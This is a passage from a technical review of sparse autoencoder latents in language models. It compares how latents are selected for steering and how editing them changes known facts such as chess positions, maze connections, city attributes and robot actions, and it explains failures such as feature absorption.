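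Other latents affect which positions an attention head takes information from. Each head weights positions by comparing a query at the current position with keys at that position and earlier ones. Liu and Deng pass decoder directions through the query and key matrices of the next layer and simulate this comparison among all the latents. They call a latent a query specialist if, with that latent as the query, at least one head would give over 95% of its attention to just ten latents. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of latents meet this definition, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a query specialist typically changed the head's real attention at least 43 times as much as removing a control latent. The controls failed the specialist criteria at every head, so this compares extremes, but it shows that a latent can strongly affect the model's computation without promoting any recognisable word.

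### Scoring latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues turn the two grounds for selection into an input score and an output score. Both start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a latent. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To get the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the largest latent activation on that prompt. They find the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

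P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the first factor is almost exactly 1 for any token the model is at all likely to produce. The score is therefore close to the probability of one token.

The "primary" latent from layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A latent from layer 22, whose listed tokens are all forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the layer 22 latent made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

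Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, while latents in between scored low on both. The researchers then steered with each latent on 50 prompts and counted the listed tokens in the resulting texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text without selection and 1.1 to 1.4 for latents with output scores above 0.9. Selecting late layers alone gave about 0.8, so the gain from selecting by output score does not come only from favoring late layers.

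However, this success is partly circular, because the output score measures whether a latent makes its listed tokens likely after one prompt, and the evaluation counts the same tokens after other prompts. A fairer test would use a judge who works from the name of the concept instead of the token list.

### The dispute over AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, uses such a judge. The model answers ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards a concept. A GPT-4o model then scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues chose SAE latents by their public labels, which is selection by input, and concluded that even simple baselines did better than SAEs.

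Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's set of 500 concepts, excluding latents whose output scores fell below a threshold. They compared their results with the published ones:

| Method | Source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | AxBench | 0.777 | 0.764 |
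| LoRA (small trained change to weights) | AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained edit along one direction) | AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

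With the strictest filter, SAE steering comes close to LoRA at layer 20 and beats ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Prompting still scores about twice as high as SAE steering at both layers. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is correct relative to AxBench's own SAE scores. But their unfiltered scores are already higher than AxBench's, a difference that selection can't explain. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the total gain was present before filtering, and the filter raised the score by only a fifth. At layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the gain.

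The filtered scores aren't quite comparable with the baselines either. Each concept in AxBench has its own latent, so dropping latents also drops concepts. If the filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, these may be easier than the full set used for the baselines. A fair comparison would score LoRA and prompting on the same reduced set. At layer 20, a threshold of 0.001 also gives a higher score (0.373) than the stricter threshold of 0.01 (0.338), so chance may play some part in these averages.

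### Selecting latents with labelled text

Jørgensen and Hansen say in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They use the same model and the AxBench rating scheme but choose latents and concepts differently. Their labels are tags, such as "baseball", that users gave to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent counts as predicting a tag for a post if it fires on more than a certain fraction of the post's tokens. They score each latent-tag pair with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They require at least 50 posts with the tag and an output score above 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs. This method selects latents mainly by input, using labels written by people instead of summaries by a language model.

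They steered at layers 17 and 32 with SAEs of about 131,000 latents. On several forums the average rating matched AxBench's published score for LoRA, which would put these SAEs well above the difference of means. Prompting, arguably the simplest baseline, still scored higher. Their attempts to steer Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs for that model did not work well.

This comparison is even less closely matched than the one by Arad and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen used new concepts and layers, and they tuned the strength separately for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all. They also added the reconstruction error back after each edit, whereas the edit that Arad and colleagues describe passes only the decoder's output to the next layer. Prompting scored higher with the forum tags than with the public labels, which suggests that the new concepts are easier to write about. But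 on the concept rating alone, the latents scored nearly as high as prompting, so easier concepts don't explain everything. The selection method was tuned without layer 17 and four of the forums, which makes overfitting a less likely explanation too.

Their most surprising result is that dropping the output score made little difference. Latents that matched a tag well usually steered towards it, whereas in the experiments by Arad and colleagues, latents that fired on a word seldom produced that word. The kind of concept probably explains the difference. A text about baseball usually stays about baseball, so we would expect a latent that tracks the topic of a whole post to promote more text on that topic. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a latent that recognises the single word "primary". Selection by input may therefore be adequate for topics and poor for single words, but the position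 of a chess piece is not like either of these.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best rule. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, which suggests that an SAE often splits one concept among several latents. In that case, changing only the best latent leaves part of the concept unchanged.

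### One latent in many contexts

Researchers who select latents by their effect on the output usually test only a few prompts, so they assume that a latent will have a similar effect elsewhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this assumption on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with three SAEs of about 65,000 latents each. For every context where a latent fired, they ran the model with the SAE's full reconstruction and again with that latent removed. They took the difference in logits as the latent's effect in that context.

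The effect can vary even though the decoder direction is fixed, because later layers process the change differently in different contexts. The researchers scaled each effect to length 1 and took the average cosine similarity between pairs. For n effects v₁ to vₙ, this is

C = (‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

C is 1 if all the effects point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Hoang and colleagues count a latent as having one consistent direction if C is at least 0.80. If C is lower, they check whether the latent's effects lie along an axis, form separate clusters or occupy a space of a few dimensions. They require at least eight contexts and use at most 64.

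One set of latents came from a task in which an edit should change the country that the model assigns to a city without changing facts such as its language. The researchers trained a mask to select latents for this edit:

| Type of SAE | Latents with enough contexts | One consistent direction | Some low-dimensional structure | Diffuse or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
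| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK (nested dictionaries) | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

The few latents missing from the last three columns had effects along one axis with both signs or in separate clusters.

The researchers also selected latents that fired in at least 90% of the examples of a task, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Three of the 239 selections had a consistent direction. Removing nine of the selected latents from the TopK SAE still cut accuracy on one word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active sets of nine left it at 93.6% on average.

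This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a fixed steering vector, but it may be less of one for state editing, where the right effect often depends on the context. Suppose a latent represented only a white bishop on c1. Removing the bishop in an open position should make its moves less likely. If pawns block the bishop, removing it changes none of its moves but may open a path for a rook. The two edits change the logits in different directions, and both changes are correct. Hoang and colleagues similarly note that copying "apple" and copying "car" require different outputs. Their measure therefore can't distinguish a clean state variable from a latent with erratic effects.

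The counts also include many latents that may have little effect. The mask for the ReLU SAE selected 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the dictionary, and the researchers kept any effect larger than numerical zero. Scaling every effect to length 1 gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one, so rounding errors could make some weak latents look inconsistent. Breaking the counts down by size of effect would show whether the strong latents are more consistent.

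### Selecting latents for a state edit

Steering scores measure side effects poorly because they reward a visible shift in the text. Jørgensen and Hansen give an example of lenient scoring in which the instruction asked for names for a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school. With a dinosaur latent raised, the model offered names for a "dinosaur-themed YouTube channel". The judge gave full marks for the concept and for following the instruction, and the overall score was 1.5 out of 2. This would be a failed state edit because the model changed what the channel was about.

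Choosing latents by output score could also pick the wrong ones. Latents score high if they directly promote particular tokens, and most of those latents are in late layers. But Davis and colleagues' probe edits worked best from layer 3 to layer 7 of 12, and latents in the middle of Gemma 2 tend to score low on both input and output. In chess, a latent could score high just by making the token "c1" less likely, a shortcut that the legality score can't detect either.

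In some positions, we can distinguish a latent that merely suppresses "c1" from one that represents the bishop. Suppose White has a rook on a1, nothing on b1 and a bishop on c1. The model has just received "a1", so it must predict where the rook lands. The rook can't land on c1 while White's bishop is there. If an edit removes the bishop from the represented board, c1 becomes legal and its probability should rise, whereas a latent that merely suppresses "c1" would lower it.

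For a state edit, it makes sense to use both kinds of evidence but replace the output score with one that covers the whole board. The experimenter can start with latents that match the fact in labelled positions. Most facts will probably need several, since single latents matched the board poorly even in the best chess SAE of Karvonen and colleagues. The experimenter then changes each candidate and reads all 64 squares with linear probes at a later layer. A good candidate changes the reading for its own square much more than the readings for other squares. For small edits, the gradient method of Guo and colleagues could estimate these changes without a separate run for each latent. The final test should use new games, because some of the thousands of candidates will look precise by luck.

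## Setting latents directly to change a known fact

After choosing some latents, an experimenter can edit the model by setting them to new values, without using probe weights. Several teams have tried this on facts where they know what the correct output should be after the change, such as a path through an altered maze. It worked well in at least one small maze-solving model but has rarely been precise in language models.

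### Keeping the reconstruction error

The experimenter encodes the activation h as latents z and changes the chosen entries, which gives z'. The decoder then turns both versions back into vectors, and the experimenter adds only the difference between them:

h' = h + Dec(z') − Dec(z)

The decoder's bias cancels, so each changed latent j moves the activation by (z'_j − z_j) times its decoder direction. A latent that already has the desired value adds nothing, whereas a decoded probe edit adds the same direction to every activation. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this edit residual-preserving because the edited activation h' retains the reconstruction error.

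The alternative is to pass Dec(z') itself to the next layer, which discards the error. Suppose a model reads facts A, B and C from the three coordinates of its activation, and the SAE has latents for A and B only. It also makes both slightly too small. To remove A, the experimenter sets A's latent to zero:

| Vector | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation h | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction Dec(z) | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
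| Decoded edit Dec(z') | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Error-preserving edit h' | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing the activation with Dec(z') removes C along with A. C would have vanished even if no latent had changed, but someone who saw only the output might conclude that A's latent also controls C. The error-preserving edit leaves B and C unchanged, but it also keeps the 0.2 of A that the SAE missed. If the SAE had captured only half of A, the other half would remain.

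Jin and colleagues found an extreme case in which reconstruction alone damaged a model's performance. OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, completed 68% of its simulated tasks. When they replaced the activations at layer 16 with SAE reconstructions, it completed none, although the reconstructions explained 99.9% of the variance. Even at layer 31, the best of the four layers they tried, it completed only 34.8%. OpenVLA chooses each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can change a choice, and the mistakes build up as the robot moves. A second model, π0.5, outputs continuous movements and still completed at least 95% of its tasks with reconstructed activations.

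An experimenter who does replace the activation should therefore compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, as well as with the original model.

### Grading precision

A precise edit changes the target fact and leaves related facts unchanged. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, measure both with pairs of inputs. They run a language model on a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" but set the chosen features to the values they take for Tokyo. The advantage of this method, called an interchange intervention, is that each feature gets a value that really occurs. If the features encode only the continent, the model should now answer "Asia" but still say that people in Paris speak French.

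Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to that of the other city. Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same. Huang and colleagues combine them as

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

An edit that does nothing has an Iso of about 1 and a Cause of about 0, so it scores about 50%. Similarly, the unedited model scored 41% in the chess experiment. It is better to report Cause and Iso separately, next to the scores for making no edit and for swapping the whole activation.

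The size of the edit matters too, because replacing the entire activation will change almost any fact. To control for size, Jin and colleagues compute the length of the SAE edit at every step, δ = ‖h' − h‖, and move the original activation the same distance along other directions, including a random direction, a principal component and a difference of means. The same method works for a linear probe or a direction trained with supervision. Alternatively, experimenters can adjust the edits until they all change the target fact equally often, then count how many neighbouring facts each one changes.

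Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compare several methods by describing each as encoding an activation into features, changing a feature and decoding the result. For the logit lens, the features are token scores, and the decoder is the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix. The tuned lens adds a learned linear map. To edit with either lens or an SAE, they set one feature to a multiple of the largest feature value. They tested four language models on 210 open-ended prompts and compared how often the intended concept appeared in the text when edits moved the activations by the same distance. The lenses did better than SAEs and probes on simple concepts, but edits often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model worked better than editing.

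This comparison puts the SAEs at a disadvantage. Bhalla and colleagues replace the activation with the SAE's decoded output but add probe directions to the original activation, so only the SAE edit drops the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This reconstruction error also counts towards the SAE's edit distance. At a cosine similarity of 0.97, as in the chess SAEs, the error is about a quarter of the activation's length before any latent is changed. Bhalla and colleagues also attribute some of the SAEs' failures to unreliable latent labels. Because an open-ended prompt has no single correct continuation, we can't tell from the results whether an edit left other facts unchanged.

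### Connections in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained two small transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, on mazes written as text. Each input lists the connections between cells, each followed by a semicolon, and then gives the start and the target. The model then writes the path. The original mazes have no loops, so only one path is correct. Stan solved 96.6% of them and Terry 94.3%.

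In both models, attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two connected cells to the semicolon that follows them. Spies and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream just after this layer. For each possible connection, they trained a decision tree to predict whether that connection came just before a semicolon, using the latents at that semicolon. In Terry, a single latent was enough for almost every connection. In Stan, there were two, one for the particular connection and another that responded to semicolons in general.

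To add a connection, the researchers set its latent at every semicolon in the input to the highest value they had observed. To remove a connection, they set its latent to zero. They tested each connection on 200 mazes and counted an edit as successful if the model's path fitted the altered maze. Switching latents on worked more often than switching them off.

In Stan, switching a connection on succeeded 35% of the time, and every removal failed. The failed removals are weak evidence about Stan's latents, because each removal test starts from a maze with one extra connection, which makes the input longer than any Stan trained on. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the text and fails on such inputs even without an edit. So Stan could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers switched it on in the latents, although it failed when the same connection appeared in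 the text.

Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. But the two edits also differ in strength. Young (2026) notes in *WriteSAE*, which studies another kind of SAE, that an experimenter can raise a latent as far as they like but can lower it only to zero. Another possible reason is that the edits change only the semicolons, so after a removal, later layers still have access to the two connected cells at their own positions in the text.

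These edits replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction. The replacement itself seems to have done little harm, since the average token error in both models was the same with and without the reconstruction. For Terry, though, this is a weak check, because even setting the activation to zero raised the error only from 8.18 to 8.52.

The layout of the input probably helped the SAEs. Each semicolon follows just one connection, and the SAEs use 21 to 28 latents per token on average, which is more than enough to represent one connection. The chess SAEs had to represent a whole board with fewer latents. A maze path is also a limited check on side effects, because an edit could disturb connections elsewhere in the maze without changing the path.

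### Names and positions in a sentence

Facts with exact answers are rarer in language models, but simple sentences can provide some. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attributes determine how the model processes the sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of them comes first. Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved, which made it possible to edit their activations.

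Makelov and colleagues first built a dictionary from labels. The vector for an attribute value is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the overall average. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the vector for Anna. Averaging works here because the three attributes are independent in the test sentences. For correlated attributes, they recommend essentially the joint pattern described earlier.

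They compared each edit with inserting the activation from a real sentence that differed only in the chosen attribute. The supervised edits produced the same next token as this insertion more than 80% of the time.

The SAEs got considerable help in this test. For each sentence, a search algorithm knew both the original activation a_s and the desired activation a_t. It looked for at most k latents to remove from the original or add from the target so as to minimise

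‖a_s − Σ_removed z_i d_i + Σ_added z'_i d_i − a_t‖

Here z and z' are the latents of the original and target activations, and d_i is a decoder direction. The search can choose different latents for every sentence, and nobody has to interpret them, so a failure is hard to blame on poor labels. However, the search is greedy and may miss the best set of latents.

With SAEs trained only on sentences of this type, editing 2 to 6 latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The results for the subject were mostly uninformative because the model often gave the right token without any edit. SAEs trained on general web text did much worse and often needed edits to 32 or more latents for a measurable effect.

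To measure the size of an edit, the researchers gave each latent a weight equal to its share of the reconstruction:

weight_i = z_i d_i · (â − b_dec) / ‖â − b_dec‖²

Here â is the reconstruction, b_dec is the decoder's bias, and the weights add up to 1. Edits with the general SAEs often removed a total weight close to 1, so they discarded almost the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the test sentences with random decoder directions kept fixed during training. These controlled the model about as well as the general SAEs but much worse than the ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences. The researchers didn't tune any of the SAEs exhaustively, so better ones may exist. They also found that adding and removing latents worked better on the actual activation than on its reconstruction.

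In one failure, the SAEs found latents for many indirect objects but hardly any subjects, even though both names affected the output of the attention head about equally. The cause was that the vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer. When the researchers shrank them, more latents for subjects appeared. So even a small difference in length can affect which facts get latents.

This test would also be useful in chess. An experimenter could take two positions that differ in one pawn move, give the first position all the latents of the second while keeping the first position's reconstruction error, and check the model's moves. If this failed but swapping the raw activations worked, choosing latents more carefully would be unlikely to help, because the necessary difference would be in the error.

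### Cities, countries and continents

Facts about cities are harder to separate than names in a sentence because a city's country, language and continent are closely related. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, using attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Their SAE had 16,384 latents, and they used a linear classifier to choose which ones to swap. They compared the SAE with other methods, including differential binary masking, which learns which neurons (the coordinates of the activation) to swap, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace that gives the desired answers when swapped between inputs.

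| Method | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Binary mask over neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Since doing nothing scores about 50%, the SAE and the probe did little or no better than that on this measure. They may still have changed many target answers while also changing other facts. Even the best method left much room for improvement, partly because some attributes are closely linked. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude.

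Huang and colleagues put the SAE at a disadvantage in two ways. They decoded the edited latents without restoring the reconstruction error, and they chose latents by how well each one predicted an attribute. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the second disadvantage by training a mask to select latents that gave the right answers when swapped. They tested four public SAEs on 40 cities, which make 1,600 ordered pairs. The table gives their results at layer 1 for edits meant to change a city's country but not its continent. The last column measures the model's knowledge of the cities when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction with no swap.

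| Features | Country changed | Continent kept | Average | Knowledge after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% | 100% |
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 95% | 51% | 73% | 95% |
| Bloom SAE (ReLU) | 49% | 36% | 43% | 56% |
| Apollo SAE, trained on the model's output | 84% | 24% | 54% | 67% |
| Apollo SAE, also trained on later layers | 86% | 33% | 59% | 1% |

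The last row is puzzling because a model that has lost 99% of its knowledge should not be able to name the new country 86% of the time. Chaudhary and Geiger may have measured the two figures under different conditions.

The OpenAI SAE matches the neurons, but this means little because the neurons barely separate the two facts. To change the country but keep the continent, the neuron mask swaps 89% of the coordinates, which is close to swapping the entire city. A complete swap would change the country almost every time and keep the continent only when both cities shared one. To change the continent but keep the country, the neuron mask swaps only 12% of the coordinates. It keeps the country 97% of the time and gives the right continent 48% of the time. Swapping nothing would give much the same result if nearly half the pairs shared a continent. The OpenAI SAE's scores are similar to the neurons'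 on both tasks, and its mask for country edits swaps about two-thirds of the active latents. DAS scores over 90% on both facts in both tasks, which shows that the model has separate subspaces for them.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extends the comparison to more tasks. It uses the name task from above, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each input has a fixed partner, such as the same question with its answers in a different order. A method succeeds if swapping its features has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable in a simple causal model of the task. DAS did best, and SAE latents were no better than neurons.

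DAS is trained on the kind of swap that the benchmark grades, so its score is more a measure of what is possible than a fair target for an SAE. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a later competition on the same benchmark made substantial gains with nonlinear maps. Perhaps some variables don't occupy a linear subspace, in which case an SAE's linear decoder would have trouble writing them. But a flexible map trained to produce the right outputs may also do some of the model's computation itself.

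The contrast with the maze model suggests why cities are so difficult. Terry's SAE trained on mazes like those in the test, and connections vary fairly freely from one maze to another. Ordinary text never places a city in both Japan and Europe, so an SAE trained on it can combine a country with its continent in one latent without increasing reconstruction error, even though the model has a separate subspace for each. DAS can find these subspaces because its training includes the impossible combinations. Training on the right sentences also helped in the name task, where the attributes varied independently.

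### Events in robot control

Jin and colleagues tested the error-preserving edit on the two robot models, using latents tied to events such as grasping or releasing an object. To find these latents, they located key points in the path of the robot's hand, grouped similar points from repeated runs, and ranked latents by how sharply their activations rose or fell around these events. They then set the top-ranked latents to zero, one at a time.

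In OpenVLA's last layer, this reduced the average success rate from 68% to 48.8%. Zeroing the latents that were simply most active around the events reduced it to 63.8%, and zeroing random latents had almost no effect. The timing of a latent's activity thus helps identify the latents that matter for success. In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, zeroing a highly ranked latent usually made almost every run fail, regardless of the ranking used.

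These latents affect the robot's behavior, but the edits aren't precise. Suppressing a latent chosen for an event in one task lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 17.8 percentage points on that task and by 17.3 on a different one. For π0.5, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. The latents probably contribute to movements that many tasks share.

Some of the damage also comes from the size of the edit. With edits of equal length, π0.5 had the following success rates:

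| Edit to π0.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| Selected SAE latent, reduced to 60% | 77.0% |
| Principal component | 79.5% |
| Random direction | 89.0% |
| Difference of means | 90.5% |

The random direction caused a drop nearly half as large as the SAE edit's, and the confidence intervals for the SAE latent and the principal component overlap. In OpenVLA, no edit in this comparison had a clear effect.

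Amplifying a latent sometimes changed a movement without making the task fail. In two tasks, raising a latent to 1.5 times its normal value made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 and 7.2 cm higher on average, and the model still completed every run. One of these latents came from a random sample, so finding it did not require the event ranking. Jin and colleagues found it harder to produce a new behaviour, which requires several coordinated actions.

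### Writes to a recurrent memory

Some language models store information in a matrix that they update at every token. In one design, Gated DeltaNet, each update adds the product of two vectors, k vᵀ. Young trained SAEs whose decoder directions are matrices of this form, so one can replace one of the model's own updates. To test this, Young replaced an update with the most active latent's matrix at its normal strength and measured the change in the model's output distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The correct result is no change, which gives a divergence of zero. The controls were deleting the update and inserting a random matrix with the same coefficient.

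| Model and layer | Median KL, latent | Median KL, deletion | Median KL, random | Latent better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

(Mamba-2 has a different kind of update, and Young adapted the decoder to it.) The latents beat deletion in 92.4% of the Qwen cases overall, so their directions carry information about the updates. But beating deletion is a low standard. At layers 1 and 17, the latent reduces the median divergence by less than a third, and the output still changes a lot.

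Young also made Qwen produce chosen words by writing to the memory at three consecutive positions. Words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Across all 1,200 trials, which included three other groups of words, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25%, which implies that every success came from this one group. The same method had no effect in Mamba-2. The directions for these edits came from a formula based on the model's output weights, so their success isn't evidence for the SAE.

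The substitution test failed in a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, where the latents beat deletion only 48% of the time. Yet this model's SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the small model's, though the two errors are comparable only if the memories have similar scales. Young concludes that an SAE can get better at reconstructing the memory without learning directions that match the individual updates, and proposes adding that match to the training objective.

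## What a failed test says about the feature basis

A decoded edit can fail because the SAE's latents aren't the model's own variables, but it can also fail because the SAE dropped the fact, the experimenter built the edit badly, or the model doesn't store the fact as a direction at all. The remedy depends on the cause. A denser SAE might recover lost information, for example, but no SAE would help if the state isn't linear.

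### Four explanations and the case for each

The simplest explanation for a failed test is that the SAE lost the information. A very sparse SAE may omit facts with short vectors, even if the model relies on them. Vector length similarly affected which names got latents in the GPT-2 experiment by Makelov and colleagues. If no latent varies with a fact, no set of weights on the latents can read it, and decoding those weights writes little more than noise.

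Davis and colleagues favour the explanation that the SAE kept the information but divided it into the wrong latents, which they call fragmentation. The best support comes from the chess SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues, whose latents together recovered much of the board but matched individual facts poorly. A probe can still read a fact from such latents, but an edit made by decoding the probe's weights may change other facts too, as in the earlier example with a mixed latent.

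The test may have failed because of the edit itself. In the chess model, even ordinary probe edits work only at certain strengths and layers. A decoded edit could point in the right direction and still fail because the experimenter made it too weak, applied it at too late a layer or included the decoder's bias. This explanation is also the easiest to test, since it requires no new SAE.

Finally, the model's state may not be a set of independent linear directions. A latent adds the same direction in every context. Suppose a model stores the hour as a point on a clock face. Moving from noon to one o'clock takes the opposite vector from moving from six to seven, so no single direction moves every hour forward by one. A dictionary could have one latent for each hour, but activating two of them at half strength would give a point inside the circle, which the model never produces. Lei, Ciobanu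 and colleagues (*Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, 2026) cite a proposal by Fel and colleagues that concepts in vision transformers are convex regions instead of directions, but they can't verify that language models share this geometry. A representation can also look nonlinear because of how researchers label it. The board state in a model trained on Othello looked nonlinear until researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

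### How a latent goes silent on some words

A latent can match a concept well and still miss some of its clearest cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with a task in which Gemma 2 2B names the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at the word's token, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. No SAE had single latents that classified first letters as well as the probes did.

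Some of the difference came from feature splitting, in which a concept with one latent in a small SAE gets several narrower ones in a larger SAE. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. The split does little harm, because a probe that uses both latents recovers the letter.

The other cause, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, is harder to notice. In an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent fires on most words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does. It therefore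 adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main latent usually would.

To check that the model uses this, the researchers set the "short" latent to zero. The correct letter's lead over the average of the other letters fell by more than 6 logits, while no other latent's effect came close to 0.5. After they removed the S probe's direction from the "short" latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. For this word, the "short" latent contained the information about the letter.

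Absorption follows from the training loss whenever one feature implies another. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", at right angles and of length 1. The activation for "short" is p + c. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with two latents, in which δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder direction | Activation on "short" | Activation on other S words |
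|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | p − δc | p | 1 − δ | 1 |
| "Short" | c | c + δp | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction of "short" is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c, which is perfect for every δ. But the sum of the activations is 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the S latent does not activate.

Training an SAE produced the same pattern. The researchers made artificial activations from four features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the latent for the narrower one. When the narrower feature came with the general one only 95% of the time, the general latent still fired, but more weakly. A Batch TopK SAE, which has no penalty on the sum of activations, also showed absorption.

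A linear probe on all the latents can undo absorption by adding the S latent and the "short" latent. However, it needs a suitable weight for every word whose latent has absorbed the letter, and it can't learn one for a word missing from its training data. A readout from a single latent can't correct for absorption at all.

Absorption may do only modest damage to a decoded edit. At δ = 1, giving both latents a weight of 1 decodes to p + (c + p) = 2p + c, and p accounts for 80% of the squared length. If ten words had absorbed the letter and the word directions were all at right angles, p would account for 121/131, or 92%. Absorption does more harm to an edit that sets latents directly. For example, switching off the S latent on "short" changes nothing because that latent is already off.

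Chanin and colleagues tried an edit of this kind. For each word, they set the latent for its real first letter to zero and raised the latent for a random new letter to its average value on words that start with that letter. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the model often named the new letter. SAEs with about 16,000 latents did better than those with 65,000, and an L0 of 75 to 150 worked best. These results are averages across words, and the edit changed the answer completely for some words but had no effect on others. Absorption could explain these failures, though the researchers didn't test this.

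They attribute the pattern across SAEs to how well the latents classify letters. This explanation fits L0 less well, because latents in the first half of the model had their best F1 scores at an L0 of 25 to 50. Recall may matter more than F1 for the edit, since an edit can switch off a latent only where it fires. At a higher L0, letter latents fired on more of the words that start with their letter, but also on more words that don't.

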